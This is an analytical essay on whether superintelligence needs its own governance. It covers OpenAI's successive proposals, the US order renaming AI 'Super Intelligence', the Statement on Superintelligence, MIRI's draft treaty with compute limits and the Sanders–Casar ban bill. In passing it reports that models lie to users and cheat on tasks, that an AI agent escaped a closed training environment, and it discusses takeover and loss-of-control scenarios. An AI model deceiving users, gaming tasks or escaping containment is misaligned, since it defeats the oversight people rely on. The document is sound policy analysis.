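# Does Superintelligence Require Governance Separate from the Regulation of Current AI Systems?

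## What superintelligence, current AI and separate governance mean in this debate

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Several large companies say they are trying to build it. Developers, scholars and politicians now argue over whether it would need its own laws and institutions, separate from the rules for "current AI", meaning the chatbots, coding agents and image generators that people already use. They disagree about danger and law, but a surprising amount of the argument is about terminology, because philosophers, AI companies and, since September 2026, the United States government define the main terms differently.

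### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier models

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI building more capable AI, which then does the same, with little or no human involvement. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience in 1993 as the "technological singularity".

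The word superintelligence gets its present meaning largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He used the word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human thinking in almost every field that people care about. He argued that such an intellect would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. Most later proposals centre on the danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

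Bostrom's definition sets two conditions, breadth and margin. Breadth excludes a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Margin is harder to pin down. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that AI developers have a few different definitions. Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of mylo AI, told the reporter that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", which requires no particular lead. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had a much larger lead in mind when he doubted that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A system slightly better than the best specialist in each field would satisfy Zidkia's wording, would probably fail Bostrom's, and would be far less capable than the one Wang described.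 Anyone drafting a statute would have to decide how large a lead to require.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Most writers treat it as the stage before superintelligence, but the boundary is not sharp. Bostrom counted speed as one route to superintelligence, so a machine that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, would qualify. On that view, an AGI could become superintelligent by running on more or better hardware, without gaining any new abilities.

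A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Because models are compared with each other and not with people, there is always a frontier, and last year's frontier models drop out of it. Governments can therefore make rules for frontier models today, whereas a law on superintelligence would as yet have nothing to apply to, but they need a way to decide which models count. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary framework for developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury must develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will then use to classify new models. Developers in the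 framework may ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify. Otherwise, heise online points out, a company might underestimate its own model, release it, and break its commitment by accident.

### Four questions inside one

The question of whether superintelligence requires separate governance combines four questions, and people who disagree about one often talk as though they disagree about all four.

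1. Should the most advanced systems have different rules from other AI?
2. Should a different institution apply those rules?
3. Should states agree on the rules in an international forum?
4. Should the rules, the institution and the forum exist before the systems do?

Different rules could require a licence to train a model, or tests by outsiders before its release. They could also impose pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safeguards can keep up. Whoever writes the rules must choose whether to create a new agency or use existing ones. An international agreement would also need verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

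A rule written before the system it governs exists has to describe that system in advance. Legislators do this by setting a threshold, a measured level at which stricter duties begin. The threshold can be a test score or an amount of training compute, which is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators can instead wait until the system exists and can be examined, but they risk making the rules too late.

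A government can answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, as the Trump administration does. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he argued that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, and he also pointed to American work on testing and evaluating models. The administration therefore answers no on an international forum. Its answer on separate rules is a weak yes, because its framework of June 2026 treats frontier models differently from other AI but is voluntary. It has not created a new regulator, and the NSA, CISA and the Treasury do the work instead. OpenAI's leaders, who proposed an international authority for superintelligence in 2023, answered yes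 to all four questions.

Giella reports that around the start of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The ban would cover something that does not exist, which makes sense because a ban on building something is of little use once somebody has built it.

### What ordinary regulation consists of

Separate governance here means governance apart from the ordinary regulation of AI, which is mostly law that legislatures and courts made for other purposes. Liability law lets people sue a company whose defective product or carelessness has injured them, and putting a machine-learning model in the product does not exempt the company. Consumer law forbids firms to deceive their customers, for instance about what a chatbot can do. Privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, limits what companies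 may do with personal data, including training models on it. Sector regulators also oversee AI in their own fields. A medicines and devices agency reviews diagnostic software before hospitals can buy it, a financial supervisor examines the model a bank uses to decide who gets a loan, and a road-safety authority can order a recall of driverless cars.

Some legislatures have added statutes specifically on AI. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea also has a general AI law. In the United States, states have passed many such laws, while the White House has made much of federal policy through executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot rewrite statutes. This has led to a continuing dispute over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Trump pressed for a single national approach in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring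 a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

Ordinary regulation can be strict. Approval of a medical device can take years and cost a great deal, whether or not the device contains AI. Some ordinary law applies only after harm occurs, as when courts award damages, but a device agency acts before the first sale. Someone who wants to leave current AI to ordinary regulation may therefore accept a lot of regulation or very little.

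### "Super Intelligence" in American federal usage

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had tried out the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. On the day of the order, technology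 executives also signed a separate accord with the White House, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the new name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order applies the name to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is far broader than what Bostrom and the companies mean by it. That definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives set by humans. It includes no test of capability, so a program that recommends films would seem to meet it. Trump's first AI order of his second term, in the Federal Register (2025), used the same section to define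 "AI", so the two names refer to the same systems.

The law has changed little so far, and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls the immediate change linguistic and expects the trouble to come from new federal documents using "SI" while statutes, state laws, contracts and company policies use "AI". But the order also required Kratsios to submit draft legislation within 60 days, with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the legal definition of AI. Wiley expects such a draft to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research.

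The draft was due on 28 November 2026. On 8 November, Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the order, still listed it as pending. Giella's review of the order's terms on 6 December gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no successor, and no draft appears to have become public by then. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he had to send a text to the president, not publish one. If the draft's definition included a level of capability, American law would for the first time have a category close to superintelligence in the older sense. If it repeated the present wording under the new name, the confusion now found in official correspondence would enter statute too.

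For now, careful reading can mostly prevent the confusion. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A reader who knows the older meaning could easily assume that the force prepares for machines that exceed human ability, but under the order's definition it covers AI of every kind. Applying the federal definition to Sanders's proposal causes the opposite error, because its ban on superintelligence would then cover all AI, including film recommendations.

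Not everyone has adopted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that is close to, or has reached, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly the older meaning. Giella found both terms on the websites of federal departments, sometimes on the same page. Spelling only partly distinguishes the two meanings. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the White House "Super Intelligence", but journalists use the single word for both meanings.

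From here on, "superintelligence" has its older meaning of AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The capitalized "Super Intelligence" appears only in the names and documents of the federal government, where it means AI in general.

### The five positions

Supporters of a two-tier approach would leave AI below some threshold to ordinary regulation and put systems above it under a separate, stricter regime. Prohibitionists would ban the building of superintelligence but allow other AI to develop freely. Supporters of a graduated regime want a single legal framework whose duties increase in steps with a model's capability or risk. Scholars who regard AI as a normal technology expect existing laws and institutions to cope with it as they did with earlier inventions, and see no need for a separate regime at any level. Critics of the division itself argue that the harms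 of present systems and the dangers of future ones have common causes, so dividing them misdescribes the problem.

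## The case for special rules for superintelligence and ordinary rules for the rest

OpenAI is the clearest advocate of special rules for superintelligence and ordinary rules for other AI. Its leaders first published the idea in May 2023 and have returned to it several times. They have since changed their minds about who should enforce the special rules and, more recently, about how much AI the ordinary rules should cover.

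### OpenAI's proposals from 2023 to 2026

The earliest version is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist. By superintelligence they meant future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could first adopt parts of this regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either inside one project set up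 by major governments or by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability. They preferred this approach to a ban because they thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

Companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licence and face no audits of this kind. The authors judged that the AI of 2023 had risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of dealing with them were adequate. They did not say how far above GPT-4 the threshold should be, or whether AGI would fall above or below it.

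Two and a half years later, AI could outperform the best humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) put such systems nearer 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but still kept them in the lower tier. OpenAI wanted AI of "around today's capability levels" to spread everywhere, with minimal new regulatory burdens on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses. It also opposed a patchwork of fifty state laws. For superintelligence, it expected to work with the executive branches and agencies of several countries, such as their AI safety institutes, on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It no longer proposed an international authority with powers of inspection.

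The tiers had also changed. In 2023 they were two classes of system, which an inspector could in principle tell apart. In 2025 OpenAI described two schools of thought about the future. One expects AI to progress like earlier technologies, slowly enough for people and laws to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to arrive and spread faster than anything society has dealt with. Most of the ordinary measures would be useful either way, but governments would need the extra coordination only if the second school is right. A government therefore has to decide which forecast it believes, perhaps years before it can check.

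By May 2026 OpenAI was again talking about an international body, and Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, told reporters that month that China could potentially take part, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave a fuller proposal in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They called for an organization that would coordinate the leading AI projects and allow the world to slow frontier development when safety work fell behind, but did not say whether it could carry out inspections. They also stated no exemption for lesser systems, but one of their three goals was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", so they presumably see AGI, at least in some form, as a consumer product that doesn't need an international authority's permission.

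In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The 2023 plan offered no such incentive to join.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress. Pachocki had described the mechanism eight days earlier in an essay that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to staying below a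 first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that they gave no timetable and no role to governments. Altman and Brockman also did not list which requirements the lower tier would avoid, but a developer below the first limit would presumably not have to prove anything under their scheme.

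### How the two tiers have moved

The November 2026 agreement is easier to read as something laboratories could start on while governments deliberate than as the last step in a retreat from enforcement. Taken alone, the texts of 2023, 2025 and November 2026 do suggest a steady retreat, from an international inspectorate to cooperation among agencies and then to a promise among competitors. But the call for an international organization in June 2026 does not fit that pattern, and neither does what OpenAI asked of governments that autumn. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability, which industry standards would complement but not replace. At around the same time, Pachocki wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety bars, according to The Next Web's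 *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed linked national and international standards, with the United States in the lead.

OpenAI's most detailed plan gives its main public evaluator less power to stop a developer than the company's first sketch, in 2023, gave a proposed international inspectorate. The inspectorate could have restricted deployment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 plan for American law, would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The comparison is imperfect, since one body is international and the other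 national.

The lower tier has changed more than the upper one. In 2023 OpenAI described audits as a burden that should apply only to systems far beyond GPT-4. By June 2026 it wanted every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, although nobody had built a superintelligence. It had seen early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI speeding up AI development. Lehane wrote in September that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support state bills it had not endorsed before. He would apply the federal rules to a handful of wealthy laboratories and exempt startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier.

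OpenAI therefore now proposes roughly three layers of regulation: ordinary law for most AI, a federal statute for frontier models, and agreed limits and perhaps an international body for superintelligence. There would be a series of these limits, each requiring new safeguards. OpenAI first proposed a single dividing line, so it has moved some way towards a graduated regime.

### Support outside the company

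OpenAI sells the kind of products that its lower tier would exempt from special rules, and critics say the division suits it, so it matters whether people without that interest hold the same view. Some academics hold parts of it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, argues that superintelligence would put governments in unusual circumstances, with very rapid change and a risk of catastrophe. It says policymakers should therefore give some considerations more weight than usual, such as the ability to act quickly and to coordinate worldwide if disaster threatened. The paper describes directions in which policy should move from wherever a government starts, but it doesn't draw a line below which ordinary rules would be enough.

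Twenty-five researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, took a position closer to OpenAI's in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They wanted governments to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy and focus on the few most powerful systems. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it. This is broadly a two-tier scheme, but the group also wanted much stronger oversight of existing frontier models, which OpenAI did not ask for until later. Academic support is stronger for different rules than for a different institution to apply them.

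### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets the reasoning out step by step. Put together from OpenAI's texts, it has four premises.

1. A failure of superintelligence could be worldwide and permanent, so society could not learn from the first failure and do better the next time.
2. No country can contain the danger with its own laws.
3. Licences and audits would burden ordinary developers, whose systems carry risks that existing approaches can handle.
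4. If regulators applied the same standards to all AI, they would pay less attention to the gravest risk.

The conclusion is that superintelligence needs rules and institutions apart from those for current AI.

The claim about irreversible harm separates superintelligence from most technologies that governments regulate. Cities wrote many of their fire rules after fires had killed people, and seat belts became compulsory long after cars had become common. In 2025 OpenAI likened shared standards among frontier laboratories to building codes and fire standards, and in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki compared society's preparations for AI to seat belts, crash tests and traffic laws. These comparisons suit the lower tier well but the upper tier badly, because "Governance of superintelligence" argued in 2023 that a possible existential risk rules out a merely reactive approach. Altman and Brockman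 further argued in November 2026 that a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its makers want, could still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove the need for limits.

The claim that one country's rules are not enough rests on two ideas. The first is that a country can be harmed by a system built elsewhere. The second is that a laboratory or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, in which case its own strictness does little to reduce the danger. As evidence for the second, OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI gave no figure for the loss and has an interest in seeing its rivals bound too, but it is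 easy to believe that companies have an incentive not to pause alone.

OpenAI has published less in support of the claim about burdens. A volunteer project cannot afford the audits that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can, but OpenAI has not estimated what a licence or an audit would cost, or how many developers would give up. It also now accepts that some ordinary AI deserves audits. SB 1119, one of the California bills that Lehane endorsed, would require independent audits, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use, even if those chatbots are far from the frontier. The case for auditing them is based on who uses them, so low capability does not by itself show that an audit is excessive.

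Exempting small developers also works well only while dangerous capability remains expensive. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, small developers will eventually cross it and face the burdens that the two-tier approach was meant to spare them. Raising the threshold with the frontier would keep those developers exempt, but it would also exempt systems as capable as the ones the strict rules once covered.

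"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 OpenAI post, warns that applying similar standards to lesser technology could "water down the focus", which can mean two things. A regulator has a limited number of experts, and if they work on film recommendations and customer-service bots, they have less time for the systems that could do irreversible harm. Standards can also weaken when everyone has to meet them, because legislators will not impose on a two-person startup what they might impose on a giant laboratory.

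The need for practice could also be an argument against separate rules, because inspectors who had never examined an ordinary model would have to learn on the most dangerous one. In its federal plan, OpenAI wants CAISI to acquire staff, secure computers and credibility before it takes on mandatory testing, and to add new duties gradually. This is sensible, and it implies that the people who will one day oversee superintelligence should start with existing models. OpenAI has offered no evidence from other industries about whether broad regulators neglect their gravest risks.

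### Strict rules and separate rules

If all four premises are true, the danger of permanent harm justifies strict rules that apply before anything goes wrong, and the weakness of national law justifies international rules. Neither shows that the rules must be separate from those for current AI systems. A single law could set demanding duties for the most capable systems, based on a treaty, and very light duties for the rest.

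Aviation, which Altman cited as a model in July 2026, already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets people fly a single-seat ultralight without a pilot's licence, but it holds airlines to detailed standards for crews, aircraft and maintenance. International standards also apply to the airlines' flights abroad. The same agency regulates both groups, so sparing hobbyists the airline rules did not require a separate regime for airliners.

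Only the premises about burden and dilution favour separation, and the aviation example also weakens the one about burden. An exemption protects small developers whether it appears in a general AI law or results from having two laws. The case for separation therefore rests mostly on dilution, which a general agency could partly address by giving its frontier work a protected budget and its own staff. On this reading, the arguments for the two-tier approach strongly support strict rules but give rather weak reasons to separate them from general AI regulation.

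OpenAI's 2025 recommendations contain the best reply. The company reasoned that if society cannot adapt to superintelligence in the normal way, nobody should expect "typical regulation" to do much either. Stricter ordinary regulation would then fail for the same reason as milder regulation. Courts award damages after an injury, agencies revise their standards after an accident, and companies obey because they expect to be fined if they do not. These methods require time and institutions that are still in charge afterwards. If a superintelligence could remove those conditions, the premise about irreversible harm supports separate governance after all, because these methods would no longer work.

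Even ordinary regulation that acts early, such as the approval a medical device needs before its first sale, depends on there being a sale. A developer might lose control of a system it had never offered to anyone, particularly if AI models were building their successors inside the laboratory. To address this, OpenAI's federal plan supplements its mandatory test before public release with periodic assessments by certified outsiders, who would examine the internal use of powerful models and progress towards recursive self-improvement. A regulator of superintelligence would need authority over training and internal use, and probably intelligence about foreign projects, which would make its work more like arms control than product safety.

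I think this reply succeeds in showing that the most advanced systems need different tools, but it depends on a forecast.

OpenAI made this reply conditional on the second school of thought being right. If AI instead advances slowly enough for courts, agencies and companies to adjust, the familiar methods keep working and the reply is no longer persuasive.

Diplomacy is another reason for separate rules, and it does not depend on speed. "Governance of superintelligence" (2023) proposed an international agency that would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", a rule that American courts would strike down if the United States adopted it. An international body that tried to regulate both speech and superintelligence would probably fail at both, but the two countries might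 both join one with a single narrow task. If states will agree only on a narrow subject, the need for international rules is therefore a reason for separate ones. Exemptions within one broad code would not help, because states would still disagree about what the code should contain.

That argument applies only to the upper tier. A government could accept all of it, join the agency, and still regulate chatbots, hiring software and medical AI at home as strictly as it liked. OpenAI also wants minimal new burdens on current AI, and it needs a separate argument for that. It relies on its judgement that present systems pose only the kinds of risk that societies already know how to handle.

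## The case for prohibiting superintelligence while leaving other AI free

OpenAI's leaders would let developers build superintelligence once they had shown they could control it. Prohibitionists also divide AI into two tiers and would leave most of the lower tier to ordinary law, but they would ban superintelligence until scientists know far more about how to control it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

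The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The public could therefore keep the ban in place after scientists were satisfied.

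Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, along with religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the institute in which 64% of respondents agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. However, the institute was testing support for its own position, and people who agreed with the demand in a poll might not accept the drawbacks of a ban.

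The signatories asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, not a halt to AI in general. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers said AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. But the one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how a government would recognize a forbidden project before it succeeded.

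### Why a ban and not a licence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has tried to fill those gaps. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from that book and drafts a treaty to put the prohibition into practice. Its four authors all work at MIRI.

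Their case begins with how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the model's goals into it, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why it made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have not fully succeeded in stopping their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

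Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. If they are right, licensing does not solve the problem. An inspector can approve a bridge because engineers know how to calculate the load it will bear. Without comparable knowledge of alignment, an honest inspector would have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban.

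The two camps disagree more about what should happen below the superintelligence threshold. Under OpenAI's scheme, developers could advance in steps and learn from each model how to control the next. Prohibitionists doubt that those lessons will apply to later models. They also doubt that AI can do the safety research, as some developers hope, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to rely on.

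The strength of this argument depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that society would not accept such a risk from any other technology. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most respondents to that question therefore gave a lower figure. But even a 1% chance would be far greater than nuclear regulators tolerate, so rejecting the 10% figure is not enough to defeat the argument. The main question is whether a halt would lower the risk, and what would be given up to achieve it.

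Prohibitionists also argue that a ban is easier to check than a safety standard. A standard requires experts to agree that a developer's evidence is good enough, and a developer can always dispute their judgement. A ban defined by a numerical limit leaves less to dispute. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

But a ban on superintelligence itself does not draw a clear line. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and inspectors could not safely test for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. They instead limit training compute, and set the limit well below the point where they expect danger. As a result, the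 treaty would also restrict systems that exceed the compute limit but are not superintelligent.

### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

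The main limits are on the number of operations used in training. Anyone who exceeded them without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, including code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
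| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), move it into a declared facility and register it. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own enough to be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor their use. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty.

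Compute limits alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

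A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

Responses to a violation would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It could do this even to a country that had never signed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack, but the attacker would not need its permission. A member could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

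People could still use the models that existed when the treaty took effect. Researchers could build specialized systems for diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics, and the technical body could exempt self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest ending it only after alignment researchers have demonstrated success for years and governments have set up a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

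They do not expect anyone to sign this soon. They suggest starting with hotlines and information exchanges between Washington and Beijing, then adding binding limits once both governments have tested ways to check compliance.

### The bill in Congress

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill's supporters included current employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI.

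The bill is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence because its ban has no condition for ending. The ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. The bill is also looser, because it would let development of advanced AI short of superintelligence resume under a licensing system. Its rules therefore have closer to three tiers than two.

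The bill's definition is also wider than the treaty's. It covers a system that could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and also one that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Unless the full text narrows that phrase, a prosecutor could argue that it covers a model that beats most people at most mental tasks, which is closer to AGI. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won control in November. But Trump has resisted tighter oversight and could veto the bill.

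### Objections to a ban

The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the benefits that more capable AI would bring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that existing models and specialized tools would remain. That would preserve the benefits people already have, but only some of those they might have gained. A researcher could build a narrow system to find new drugs, but could not use a much better general model to read the literature, design an experiment and notice the error in it. If the ban eventually ended, society would get those benefits late, but patients who died in the meantime would never get them. This is one reason developers such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reject a halt.

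A ban could also let states that ignored it take the lead. Scher and colleagues therefore oppose a purely American halt, which they estimate would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The same problem applies to the Sanders–Casar bill unless other countries pass something similar. They propose making China a joint enforcer and keeping chips away from countries that refuse to join. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but might find it quite difficult to detect one with fewer than 100. At the speeds they assume, 100 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit in about four months. Cheating on that scale would still produce only a model roughly as large as some that existed in 2025, which is a good reason to set the limit low.

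The draft is much better designed to stop third countries than to stop either of its founders, the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs the Council's unanimous approval, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could then rely only on its spies and on the threat of force against a nuclear power, though better verification may improve on this.

OpenAI's leaders rejected a ban in 2023 partly because they thought it would need something like global surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people permanent control over everyone else. This reply is hard to reconcile with their main argument. If nobody can align a superintelligence,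 nobody can use one to become a dictator, and only the risk of extinction can justify the surveillance. Someone who fears extinction may well accept the surveillance for that reason. The limits on teaching and publishing would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Scher and colleagues compare these limits with the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons research, but note that courts have never settled whether that rule violates free speech.

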